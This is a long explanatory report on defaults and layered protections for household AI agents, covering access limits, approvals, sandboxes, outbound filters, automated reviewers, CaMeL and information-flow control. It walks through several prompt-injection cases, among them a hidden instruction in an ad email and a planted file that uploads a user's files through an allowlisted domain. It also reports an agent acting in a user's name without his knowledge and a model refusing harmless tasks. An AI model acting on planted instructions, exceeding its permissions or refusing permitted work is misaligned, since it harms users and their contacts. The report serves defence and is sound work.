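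The *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet*, OWASP's advice to developers as republished by the security firm Y-Security, sorts actions in a similar way. Searching and reading are low risk, writing a file is medium, sending email and running code are high, and deleting a database or transferring funds is critical. It treats any action missing from the list as high risk, which is consistent with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

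The advice is sound, but the sample code contains a mistake. It should automatically approve only low-risk actions, but it compares the names of the risk levels alphabetically. "Critical" and "high" come before "low" in the alphabet, so a maker who copied the code without testing it would ship an agent that transfers funds without asking and holds back only file writes.

The low rating for reading is also doubtful in a household. For *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*, Tom's Guide asked Rishi Bhargava, co-founder of the identity-security company Descope, what consumers should guard most carefully, and he put email access first. Reading a mailbox exposes it to the agent and usually to the maker's servers, and disconnecting the account later does not undo that. The tests also cover only one action at a time, so they can miss a harmful combination. Reading a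 bank statement and opening a web page are both ordinary steps, but together they can send the statement to a stranger.

### Accounts, passwords and files

The best default is to give the agent no access to accounts until a task requires it, and then read-only access to the smallest useful part. For the school trip, that would be the folder of school messages. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners cite a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox as examples of overly broad permissions. In Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google advises giving a model tools that each do one specific thing. Limiting access this way means more setup for the woman and leaves gaps. If the teacher writes from a private address and the message lands outside the folder, the agent will miss it.

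Even with read-only access to a user's mail, an agent that can also browse the web could request a password reset for the user's shop account, read the reset link and open it. A careful maker would filter out reset links and login codes before the model sees them and have users log in themselves. Users would then have to step in whenever a site asks for a code, and the filter would still miss some unusual messages.

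Experts differ on how agents should handle passwords. Meta reportedly responded to the problems with Hatch by building a vault for reset links and login codes. Bhargava worries that an agent that gets a password through a vault can then do anything in the account. He would give each agent its own identity, which websites could recognise, with limited permissions. His company works in that field, so he has an interest in the answer, but he is right that hiding a password does not limit what an agent can do once it is logged in. The agencies likewise recommend short-lived credentials that cover only the task. Websites have to support such limits, so for now a maker may have to leave some sites out.

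For files and code, Y-Security contrasts a tool that can run any command with one that can read only a single folder of reports and skips files that look like keys. A household agent could start with access to one folder that the woman puts files into, and run code only in a sandbox. That would let it turn her receipts into a spreadsheet but not tidy her whole disk.

### Sending, spending and deleting

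The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want a human to approve any action that has a high impact or is hard to reverse. They say the designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions these are. This rules out the common shortcut of telling the model to ask "when appropriate". An agent that has misread an email may also misjudge whether to ask before its next step.

On the first day, the agent should draft messages and posts but leave the user to send them. This is less convenient, because the agent can't answer routine mail while the user is at work. The agent can fill a shopping basket but should not place the order. Bank transfers should be off, since even Bhargava, who happily uses agents to research products, says he would never let one wire money.

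The default for deleting messages can be less strict than requiring approval for each one. If the agent can move messages to a bin but can't empty it, and the bin keeps them for 30 days, the user can restore any it shouldn't have moved. This works only if the user notices the mistake within that time, so the agent should also report how many messages it moved.

People may not read what they approve. One of the ten risks Sotiropoulos and colleagues list is that an agent's confident, polished explanations mislead people into approving harmful actions. The approval screen should therefore show the recipient, amount and text taken from the pending action, as well as the agent's description of it.

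### Messages and skills

Only the owner should be able to give the agent orders on the first day. The agent should treat anyone else's words, whether they arrive by mail or chat, as material to work on. Otherwise, someone with few permissions can get a more powerful agent to do what he could not do himself, which the agencies describe as a *confused deputy*. For example, a teenager might ask the family agent to order a game with his mother's card. If he gets his own profile, with separate memory and no card, he can still use the agent for homework. The drawback of this default is that a plumber can't arrange a visit directly with the agent.

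A maker could start the agent with a small set of skills that the maker has reviewed, and stop the agent from adding others. The agencies recommend a regularly verified list of approved tools and versions. They also warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so an attacker can get a malicious skill chosen by describing it persuasively.

Pirch and colleagues suggest that each skill declare the permissions it needs, which the software then enforces. A weather skill, for example, doesn't need to read private email. The declarations would also help with updates. Delaying every update leaves known flaws unfixed, while accepting every update lets a previously harmless skill start reading email. A sensible default would be to install security fixes automatically once the maker has checked them, and to hold any update that requires new permissions. Users would get fewer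 skills than on an open marketplace, and get them later.

### Memory and training

Memory makes an agent useful, but it can also preserve an attacker's instructions. Y-Security's sample code discards each item after 24 hours. That may suit a help desk, but a family agent that forgot a child's nut allergy after a day would be annoying and possibly dangerous. A better default keeps facts the woman has stated or confirmed and lets notes from email and web pages expire. Pirch and colleagues call for tracking where each memory came from, which would make this possible. She would sometimes have to repeat herself, but a claim in a stranger's email could not become a permanent memory without her confirmation.

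Neither the agencies nor Y-Security's sheet discusses whether a maker may train its models on a user's mail. The tests suggest keeping this off, because a message's influence is hard to remove from a trained model, and the messages are sensitive and often written by other people. The woman loses nothing right away if it is off. The maker loses examples that might have improved the agent, including examples of attacks, so it may reasonably ask for them. But it should ask about particular conversations, and it should not tick the consent box in advance.

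### Background activity, records and stopping

An agent that works overnight can do damage for hours before anyone looks. On the first day, it should run only tasks that the user has started or scheduled, and stop when it reaches a limit on time or cost. If an action needs approval while the user is asleep, the agent should wait for an explicit yes before taking it, even though the user may miss something like concert tickets that go on sale at midnight.

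The money limit has to cover both what the agent spends in shops and what it costs to run the model. The running cost matters if the user pays by use, because an attacker or a simple error can keep an agent looping. Y-Security's sheet gives example alarms at ten dollars per session and 30 tool calls a minute. An alarm at night may go unnoticed, so the agencies' advice to interrupt long-running tasks suits a household better.

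She also needs a record of what the agent did. Matt Fredrikson, a computer engineering expert who runs an AI security company, told CBS News that users can ask their agent for a plain-language summary. A summary may reveal a mistake, but it is much less likely to reveal an attack. The agent that forwarded the bank statement then wrote an ordinary summary of the week's mail. The agencies recommend comparing an agent's reports with system logs, and keeping those logs where the agent cannot write to them. The software should give her a short list of messages sent, money spent, files changed and accounts opened. The list will contain private information, so others who use the family computer should not see it by default.

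The stop control should end the current task, cancel scheduled ones and suspend the agent's access to connected accounts. If it only closed the chat, the agent might start again the next morning. Stopping the agent can't recall a message it has already sent, so the record should show an undo button beside each step that can be undone and mark the steps that can't.

### The defaults side by side

| Setting | Default on the first day | Harm it limits | What the user loses | Who recommends it |
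|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected accounts | None until a task needs one, then read-only access to the smallest useful part | Theft or misuse of a whole account | Quick setup; messages outside the chosen folder | OWASP; Australian Cyber Security Centre |
| Sending and publishing | Drafts only, apart from routine answers in a task such as a sale | Leaks and unwanted promises | Automatic replies | Australian Cyber Security Centre and Y-Security, for approval of high-impact actions |
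| Spending | Agent fills the basket, user pays; no bank transfers | Fraud and wrong orders | Automatic reordering | Experts in CBS News and Tom's Guide |
| Deleting | To a 30-day bin the agent can't empty | Permanent loss | Some storage space | Adapted from the Australian Cyber Security Centre's advice on reversibility |
| Passwords, codes and reset links | Hidden from the model; user logs in | Account takeover | Tasks that need an unattended login | Adapted from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and Tom's Guide |
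| Who may give orders | Owner only; separate profiles for family | Strangers or relatives using the owner's permissions | Direct dealings between the agent and outsiders | Adapted from the Australian Cyber Security Centre's advice on identity |
| Skills and updates | Reviewed skills only; updates wait if they add permissions | Malicious add-ons | Choice and early access | Australian Cyber Security Centre; Pirch and colleagues, for declared permissions |
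| Files and code | One folder; code in a sandbox | Theft or damage on the computer | Help with the rest of the disk | Y-Security; Pirch and colleagues |
| Memory | Confirmed facts stay, other notes expire | Planted instructions | Some repetition | Y-Security, for expiry |
| Training | Off | Lasting use of private messages | Possibly slower improvement of the agent | Neither the Australian Cyber Security Centre nor Y-Security covers it |
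| Background activity | Only tasks the user started or scheduled, with time and cost limits | Unnoticed damage and runaway bills | Unplanned overnight work | Australian Cyber Security Centre; Y-Security |
| Record, undo and stop | Always on; the agent can't edit the record | Damage that nobody finds or halts | A little privacy within the household | Australian Cyber Security Centre; Y-Security |

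### People who never agreed

When the woman connects her mailbox, she also gives the agent access to what other people wrote to her, which might include a friend's account of a miscarriage or a brother's description of his debts. Friends and family may never have agreed to let an agent read their messages, Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, told the Associated Press in a story carried by the Los Angeles Times. Meta has said that Muse learns about a user and the people she interacts with from public information and from "what you've chosen to share", though the friend made no such choice.

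The advice for organisations helps little here because it mainly covers protecting their own data and systems. Requiring every sender's consent would be too strict, because people have always shown letters to a husband or an assistant, and mail companies already scan messages for spam. But an agent can read and keep much more than a husband who sees one letter, including a searchable file on everyone who has written to the family in ten years.

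Several defaults would reduce this without any action from the friend. The woman could start by giving the agent access only to recent messages from senders she chooses, leaving out group chats. The agent could use a friend's message for the task at hand without storing facts about the friend, and it could hold any reply that passes one person's information to another. When messages are selected by sender or date, no software has to read them to decide whether they are too private to read. But the agent can't tell her what Anna said about Saturday until she includes Anna.

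An agent's actions can also affect people other than its user. Robb's buyer travelled to a house for a pickup that an agent had agreed to in Robb's name without his knowledge. A short label on messages that an agent sends without review would at least have given the buyer a reason to double-check.

### Which limits should the user be unable to remove?

A *fixed limit* is a protection that the user cannot switch off. The agencies recommend constraints that agents cannot override, and OWASP AI Exchange's *General controls* includes "prohibited autonomous actions" among the boundaries an AI deployment needs. Both restrict the agent, but an administrator in a company can usually still change a bad rule. In a household, only the maker could change a fixed limit, so it needs a better justification than a default does.

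The easiest settings to justify are those that protect the other settings. An agent should never be able to widen its own permissions, edit its activity record or disable the stop control. The agencies recommend barring agents from changing their own privileges. The woman loses almost nothing under these restrictions, because she can still change the permissions herself.

Stopping users from changing any other setting is more contentious. Chris Franco, the entrepreneur who lets agents search his mailbox, decided that the benefits outweighed the risk to his privacy. Adults often make such choices about their own affairs. Someone who finds a touchscreen hard to use may have got an agent to avoid confirming every step. Fixed limits can also backfire. A user who can't give the agent a password in the approved way may paste it into the chat, where the maker's protections may not cover it. And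 a maker could use safety as an excuse to route every purchase through its own checkout.

These objections are strongest against a fixed rule that the user must approve every purchase. A maker could reasonably allow an exception for a weekly grocery order, limited to one shop, a list of goods and a maximum total, while always requiring approval for a new seller or a higher total. At worst, the user would get groceries they didn't need. Bank transfers to new recipients are riskier because one mistake can empty an account, and few people need an agent to make them unattended. Login codes and reset links are also riskier because they can open accounts that the user never meant to connect.

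Franco's argument also holds only for risks that are his to accept, such as an agent knowing about his subscriptions. He can't consent on his sister's behalf to a company training a model on her messages. A maker should therefore exclude other people's messages from training, even if the user allows training on messages she wrote herself.

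## Which protections work without the user's attention?

A limit on an agent protects the user only if something enforces it while the user is at work or asleep. Ordinary program code can do this. For example, if the agent may write only to people in the user's address book, the code can check each recipient against the list. The result is the same every time, however persuasive the email that led the agent to write. A language model can also enforce limits by reading each proposed message and judging whether the user would want it sent.

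A check written in code applies its rule even where the rule fits badly. If the user's sister is on the list of approved addresses, the check lets the agent send her a bank statement as well as a birthday greeting. A model would probably notice the difference, but it can misjudge, it can give different answers to the same request, and an attacker can write text to mislead it.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems for controlling what agents may do. They looked for rules that require little effort from users, have a precise formal definition and run deterministically, so that the same action always gets the same ruling. No system fully met all three criteria. They did not count a system as deterministic if a model writes its enforcement code, since an injected instruction could influence that code.

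### Sandboxes

A sandbox separates the programs an agent runs from the rest of the computer. The operating system enforces it, so it also covers any programs that those programs start. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for Claude Code with two boundaries. One limits which folders the agent's commands can change. The other sends all internet traffic through a *proxy*, a program outside the sandbox that passes on requests only to approved sites. Both are necessary because without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send private files out, and without the folder limit, it could alter the system and escape the sandbox.

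Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% among its own staff. This is developer data, and it counts interruptions, so it doesn't show how many attacks the sandbox stopped or how many tasks it broke. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. A household has nobody to do this configuration.

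Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, is closer to a household product. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Cowork's first version ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The agent could see only the folder the user chose to share. Users can make a shared folder read-only, writable, or writable without deletion. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working completely, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside the virtual machine and ran only code inside it.

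According to Anthropic's help centre, Cowork now reads and writes files and fetches web pages outside the virtual machine, under permissions that the app checks. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still restricts the code that the agent runs. That reasoning is fair for code, but a household agent mostly reads mail and web pages, and a mail connector can send a message without running any code in the virtual machine. Pirch and colleagues think that established operating-system techniques could mitigate many of the flaws in the four agents they tested, but that some of what agents can do remains insecure by design.

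The protection also has to start before the agent reads anything. Anthropic received several reports of flaws in Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026, and three of them involved code that ran too early. In one, a stranger's project folder could contain a settings file with a command that Claude Code ran at startup, before prompting the programmer to decide whether to trust the folder.

### Outbound filters

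An outbound filter checks where an agent is sending data. The simplest kind only compares the destination with a list of approved sites. An outside report showed Anthropic how this can fail. Anthropic's agent Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its filter approved that address. An attacker could plant a file in the user's folder with hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account, and the filter allowed the upload because the address was on the list.

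Anthropic now treats approving an address as permission for everything the agent can do there. Its repaired filter passes a request only if the request carries the session's own key. A household agent's filter could easily have the same flaw as the original. The agent has to contact the woman's mail service, and a filter that allows every request to that service lets the agent send mail to anyone. To protect her, the filter must check each message's recipient.

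That is harder when an agent works by clicking on a screen. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents COBRA, a system that uses an approved map of a website to tell apart operations on the same site, which a filter that checks only site addresses cannot do. The paper leaves open how to check the meaning of free text inside a valid request, so a permitted reply to a teacher could still contain a bank balance.

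A filter that blocks transfers to unknown destinations also works when the harmful instruction comes from the user. In February 2026, as an internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into pasting a ready-made prompt into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read a file of access keys and send the contents to an outside server. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Training offered little protection because the request came from the person the model is supposed to obey. A consumer who copies a "time-saving prompt" from social media could make the same mistake.

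Anthropic gives no figure for the legitimate requests that its filters block. In a household, the most obvious example would be a first message to a new dentist. People also need different rules. Michael and Roesner imagine a maker that allows passport details to go only to recognised airlines. This rule would be too strict for someone who uses a specialist travel service and too loose for someone who never wants the details shared.

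### Credential stores

A *credential store* keeps passwords and keys outside the model and uses them to log the agent in. When an agent needs to open a user's shop account, it requests access from the credential store. The credential store checks that the page belongs to the shop, fills in the password and returns a logged-in page. The model never receives the password, so an injected instruction can't make the model reveal it.

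Anthropic uses a similar arrangement for programmers in the web version of Claude Code. The agent's sandbox holds only a limited key. When the agent uploads code to GitHub, a proxy checks that key and confirms that the upload goes to the permitted branch, a separate line of work within the project, before attaching the real key. Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the computer's keychain and gives the virtual machine a temporary key for each session. Cancelling the temporary key does not affect the user's own login.

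The check on the branch also limits what the agent can do once it is logged in. A shop's website may offer no equivalent.

Neither of Anthropic's accounts measures how many tasks fail because of a credential store. The number is probably low, since many people already let a password manager fill in their logins. The agent would mainly get stuck on sites that ask for a code.

### Training the model to resist

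Sandboxes, filters and credential stores limit the damage after an injection has fooled the model. Training aims to make the model harder to fool by teaching it to give more weight to the user's words. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* says that the company also monitors real traffic for attacks and has outside testers attack its systems, but that even together these measures are no guarantee.

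The best recent models resist most single prompt-injection attempts. Anthropic reports that about 0.1% of them succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 on Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark from the company Gray Swan. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a newer test that Anthropic commissioned from the testing company Trajectory Labs. The test ran 72 scenarios ten times each against coding agents, some of them in a browser. With permission checks off, an average of 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

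An ordinary user could not guess such a large difference from the two products. But the test doesn't establish how the products compare, because its attacks were tuned against Opus 4.7, an older Anthropic model, and it left out both companies' own browser extensions. Anthropic itself points out that each company tests its systems with its own methods and that nobody independently verifies the results.

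Training requires no setup from the user, but it can make a model too suspicious. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks involving mail, banking and travel. They suspect the model recognised a well-known security test. The count is also hard to reconcile with the 69.1% success rate they report for the same model on those tasks, so it is weak evidence of how often a household would meet a refusal.

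### Why a low success rate can mislead

A fixed attack set contains attacks written before the test began, and an attack that fails is not revised or retried. A real attacker can reword it, try again and keep whatever works.

In Anthropic's results for Opus 4.7, the attack success rate rose from about 0.1% to between 5% and 6% after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. Much of this increase could come from repetition alone. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about 9.5% for *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 100. The measured rate is lower, perhaps because a model that has resisted an attack tends to resist similar ones.

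An attacker can target many people instead of persisting with one. If he sends the same email to a million people whose agents read their mail, a 0.1% success rate gives him access to a thousand mailboxes. Spam filters would stop many of the messages, and a careless fraudster would write worse attacks than those in a benchmark, but a success rate that seems negligible for one user can still be profitable for the attacker.

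Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 without any added protection, and none succeeded. They warn that this doesn't show the model is immune, because in a study they cite, large-scale testing with adaptive attacks broke every frontier model.

### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer is a second model that checks the agent's actions before they run. The best-documented example is in Claude Code's auto mode, where the reviewer receives what the user typed and the action the agent is about to take. Anthropic withholds the files and web pages the agent has read, so text planted in them can't reach the reviewer directly. It also withholds the agent's own explanations, so they can't lead the reviewer to a bad decision.

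Suppose a file contains an instruction for the agent to send its access keys to a website "for validation". The reviewer never reads the file, but it can see that the agent is trying to send keys to an outside site and that the user didn't ask for this. A separate scanner checks incoming text for injections and adds a warning for the agent if it finds one.

The reviewer works in two stages. A fast check gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it objects, the model considers the action again with more careful reasoning. Anthropic tested both stages on data from programmers:

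| Test set | Error measured | Fast check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by staff's agents | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the reviewer bearable to use, but it lets more of the dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for everyday overreach, but it is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

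In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a programmer asked the agent to "clean up" some work, and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the work's history. A request to "sort out my inbox" is similarly unclear about whether the agent may delete anything.

Later tests gave mixed results. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, planted synthetic attacks in real coding sessions. Auto mode's reviewer missed 12% of these attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but let through about 2% of those the old version had caught.

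Auto mode did much worse in a stress test with 128 constructed scenarios, according to a second-hand summary in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* It missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 it should have allowed (19.8%). Some of the missed actions never reached the reviewer, because auto mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without a check. Among the actions that did reach it, the miss rate was still 70.3%. Both this result and Anthropic's can be right, because Anthropic took its 52 cases from real sessions. But a reviewer that does well in ordinary use may do badly when the user's permission is unclear.

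The Trajectory Labs test also covered reviewers. OpenAI's reviewer cut the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%, so about one attempt in 17 still succeeded. None of the 720 attempts against three Anthropic models in auto mode succeeded. We can infer little from this about Anthropic's reviewer, because the models had resisted nearly all the attacks without it.

A false block usually wastes little time. The agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds a safer way by itself or asks the user for approval. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approvals. Each check by the reviewer uses some extra computing, which Anthropic stopped charging its Claude Code subscribers for in August. On 22 October 2026, the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. But its published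 figures cover only Claude Code, and nobody has yet reported how often such a reviewer makes mistakes when checking actions involving a family's mail and shopping.

Anthropic has since added a class of actions that the reviewer should never approve, even if the user asks, including sending secrets to an outside site. This resembles a fixed rule, but a model still decides whether an action belongs to the class.

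### Keeping untrusted text out of decisions

Injections will sometimes succeed, so another approach is to design the agent so that a compromised model can't choose the agent's actions. In 2023, the developer Simon Willison proposed doing this with two models. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is a working system based on this idea.

Suppose the woman says, "Summarise this week's mail and put the dentist's appointment in my calendar."

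1. The first model sees her request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of her mail. It writes a short program that fetches the messages, gets a summary and the appointment time, adds the calendar entry and shows her the summary.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. When a step involves reading mail, it passes the messages to the second model, which has no tools.
3. The second model's answers go into labelled containers. The software can pass them to the next step, but the first model never reads them.
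4. Before each tool call, the software can check where the data came from and whether a rule allows it to go to that destination.

A hidden sentence in the mail may corrupt the summary or the appointment time, but it can't add a step that sends a bank statement, because the program existed before either model processed the sentence. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property *control-flow integrity*, and it doesn't depend on the second model detecting the attack.

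This protection makes the agent less flexible. If the woman says "deal with the messages from school", the steps she needs are in the messages, but the first model has to write its program without reading them. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the effect with five models on 112 professional tasks, where a main agent gave parts of the work to others. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

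The attack tests used a different set of tasks. CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Without CaMeL, the rate varied widely by model, from 36.1% against the older GPT-4.1 to 1.5% against Fable 5 and zero against GPT-5.5. On these numbers alone, a maker using the newest models would give up many completed tasks to prevent very few attacks. The case for CaMeL is that its guarantee should hold even against an attacker who keeps rewording his email, which a fixed set of attacks can't test.

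The guarantee can fail when agents work together. In one demonstration, a main agent requested information about job applicants from a second agent and then instructed a third to send a summary to a colleague. All three used CaMeL. The main agent copied the summary into its instruction to the third agent, including a sentence that an attacker had planted in the database. The third agent treated the whole text as its user's request, so it also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents pass instructions and data separately. No attack then succeeded, but the average score fell by a further 3.2 points.

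CaMeL is also hard to apply to an agent that clicks through websites. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the first model write a plan covering every screen it could anticipate, without seeing any of them. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for agents that use ordinary tools. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the design kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

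An attacker can still choose which branch of the plan the agent follows. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. Most plans include a step for closing a cookie notice, so the researchers hid a fake notice inside an advertisement, and the agent could click it and land on the attacker's site. A rule can restrict a tool named "send email", but the effect of a click depends on what is at that point on the screen.

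### Labels that follow the data

*Information-flow control* attaches labels to data and carries them along as the agent works. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe two kinds. One marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both is untrusted. The other lists who may read the data. If the woman and her husband may read one document, and the woman and her sister may read another, then only the woman may read a text that draws on both:

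{woman, husband} ∩ {woman, sister} = {woman}

Ordinary code then applies two main rules. The agent may take a consequential action if only trusted material influenced the decision. It may also send data if every recipient is on the list of permitted readers. Anything else is blocked unless a person approves it. The rules are reliable only if the labels are right. A household can't be expected to label ten years of mail, so the maker would have to automate the labeling.

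Earlier systems of this kind, including CaMeL, completed up to 30% fewer tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark with mail, banking, messaging and travel tasks. Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, argue that this comparison is unfair because a protected agent is counted as failing whenever it needs to ask for approval, while an unprotected agent can act freely. Most real products would ask before many of those actions. When the researchers counted approvals instead, a basic version of information-flow control needed up to 1.5 times fewer and completed just as many tasks. Their own agent, Prudentia, plans around the rules and cut the number further, by a factor of up to 1.9.

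Part of Prudentia's gain comes from letting the user *endorse* a text. If an email lists ten errands, the user can mark the email as trusted once instead of approving each errand, which saves nine interruptions. But if the endorsed email contains a hidden sentence, the agent will trust that sentence too, which is the problem the labels were meant to solve.

### The hidden instruction, layer by layer

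The woman had asked her agent only for a summary of the week's mail, but the shoe advertisement contained an instruction to send her latest bank statement to a stranger. The table covers each protection separately.

| Protection | Does it stop the statement? | When the answer would change |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for code | No, because the agent uses the mail connector | The email tells the agent to run a program |
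| Filter on websites | No, because her mail service is an approved site | The email tells the agent to upload the statement to an unknown site |
| Filter on recipients | Yes, because the stranger isn't in her address book | The attacker uses a friend's hacked account, or the agent can leak the text by opening a web page |
| Credential store | No, because the agent is already logged in | The email asks for her password |
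| Model training | Very probably | The attacker rewords the email until it works |
| Automated reviewer | Probably, because she never asked the agent to write to anyone | She asked it to "deal with" her mail |
| CaMeL | Yes, because a plan for a summary has no sending step | She asked for replies, and no rule limits what they may contain |
| Information-flow control | Yes, because the stranger may not read the statement | The statement has the wrong label, or she approves the message |

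CaMeL could still let the hidden sentence into the summary as a false warning from her bank, with a phone number to call. None of the agent's actions would be wrong, and the fraud would succeed only if the woman called the number.

The two filters differ only in what they check, but the one that checks recipients stops the attack and the one that checks websites doesn't. A product advertised as "network protection" may therefore do very little to stop the most common way data leaves a household's mailbox. Pairing the two filters works best against this email, because each blocks the route the other leaves open.

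### What can be on for everyone

A sandbox for code, a credential store and a trained model can be on for every user because they require no decisions in ordinary use. The likely problems are an occasional failed start, stalled login or needless refusal. An automated reviewer should also be on as an extra check, since it wrongly blocked only about one action in 250 in Anthropic's developer data, but it is too unreliable to be the only protection for a user's bank account.

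Makers can also turn on recipient and website filters for everyone if they keep the filters narrow. Holding every message to a new address would soon annoy the user, but holding only those with attachments or text from private documents would let the agent write to a new dentist and still stop it from sending out a bank statement. This requires some of the tracking that information-flow control provides, but the labels wouldn't need the user's attention.

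CaMeL's full separation can't be on for every task yet. A loss of 13.4 points would take an agent from 80 completed tasks in 100 to about 67, and people would probably switch the protection off or choose another product. But a maker could use it whenever the steps are clear from the request, as they are for a weekly summary or a price comparison. For a request like "deal with the messages from school", the agent has to read the messages before it can plan, so the narrower filters would have to protect the user.

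## What do consumer agents ship with today?

Meta's personal agent, Muse, holds every purchase until the user approves it. But when someone signs up, Meta may automatically connect their Facebook account and use their interactions with Muse to improve its AI. Other makers also mix cautious and permissive defaults, so it makes little sense to call a whole product safe or unsafe. People choosing an agent would have to compare products one setting at a time.

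Most public information about these settings comes from the makers' help pages, which explain how a setting should work. Checking whether it works that way requires connecting an account, choosing the setting and watching the agent. Michael and Roesner did this with five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They did not test Muse, and OpenAI has since withdrawn one of the five.

### Muse

Meta set out Muse's defaults in November 2026, when the agent became available to adults in the UK. Before Muse sends an email or buys something, it shows the user exactly what it is about to do and waits for an answer. A second agent, in charge of security, keeps what Muse does and sends out within the permissions the user has granted.

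For many tasks, users can let Muse go ahead without asking again and choose how long that permission lasts. Muse needs approval for every purchase, however, and users can't turn this requirement off. This rules out automatic grocery orders, even from one shop with a low maximum, but it also prevents Muse from spending money under a permission the user has forgotten.

Muse also keeps passwords in a credential store and ignores login codes and password-reset links in a connected mailbox. Meta doesn't explain whether software removes the codes before the model reads the message, which would be much safer, or whether the model is only told to ignore them.

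Other defaults are looser. Meta writes that Muse works only with the apps and services users choose to connect. But if they sign up with an existing Meta account, Meta automatically connects any Facebook, Instagram and Threads accounts in the same Accounts Center, the page where people manage linked Meta accounts. Users can avoid this by signing up with a new account, but they have to know that before they start.

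Meta gives a harmless example of what this connection is for, in which Muse turns a recipe video that the user saved into a shopping list. But Muse can use anything the user can already see on these apps, which presumably includes posts that friends have shared with a small group. Those friends had no part in the user's decision to use an agent, and the user may not have noticed making that decision.

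Once she connects a mailbox, Muse can also review her email without being asked and tell her about anything important. Meta says Muse doesn't download the whole inbox unless she asks it to. But a stranger's email can still reach the model when she hasn't given it a task.

Muse users can change a permission or disconnect a service at any time. Muse keeps a record of what it has done, what it plans to do and every permission the user has approved. Users can also edit its memory, tell it to forget a person, or reset it, which deletes all their Muse data. Matt Robb, whose agent gave his address to a buyer, could have used these controls to withdraw his "always allow" permission, but he had no reason to look for them until the buyer arrived.

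### ChatGPT's browser and apps

Most advice on ChatGPT's agent describes agent mode, a discontinued feature that let ChatGPT work in a remote browser. By early September 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page said it was no longer available. OpenAI now directs users to ChatGPT Work, which carries out longer tasks and has its own browser.

This *cloud browser* runs on OpenAI's computers and comes with most paid plans. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, last updated in October 2026, explains that the browser has its own cookies and doesn't use the logins saved on the user's device. By default, ChatGPT asks before it opens a new website. The user can instead let ChatGPT review each address and ask only when one seems unsafe. She can also allow every website, which OpenAI does not recommend.

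Even after a user allows a website, ChatGPT should ask for separate confirmation before consequential actions, such as payments or bookings. On an allowed hotel website, for example, it can look at rooms but should still stop before it books one. OpenAI writes that ChatGPT "is designed to request confirmation" at such points, but it is unclear from this how much depends on the model's own judgement.

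To sign in, the user types her password into a form that passes it to the browser without showing it to the model. A second model first checks the request for signs of phishing. The login stays active until it expires or she clears it in the browser's settings. If she signs in once to compare electricity tariffs and forgets to clear the login, the agent may still be logged in to her electricity account the next week.

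Connected apps such as mail and calendars have different permissions. In late August 2026, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* listed four levels:

- *Always ask* covers both reading and making changes.
- *Allow read actions* lets ChatGPT read freely and ask before changes.
- *Allow low-risk actions* also lets it make changes that OpenAI considers low risk.
- *Allow all actions* removes the remaining approval prompts for supported actions.

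The third level applies unless the user or another policy changes it. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need more review include sending a message, deleting a file, changing who can see something, and making a purchase. ChatGPT may ask the user about such an action or refuse it. OpenAI's list isn't complete, so a user can't know beforehand exactly which changes ChatGPT will make without asking.

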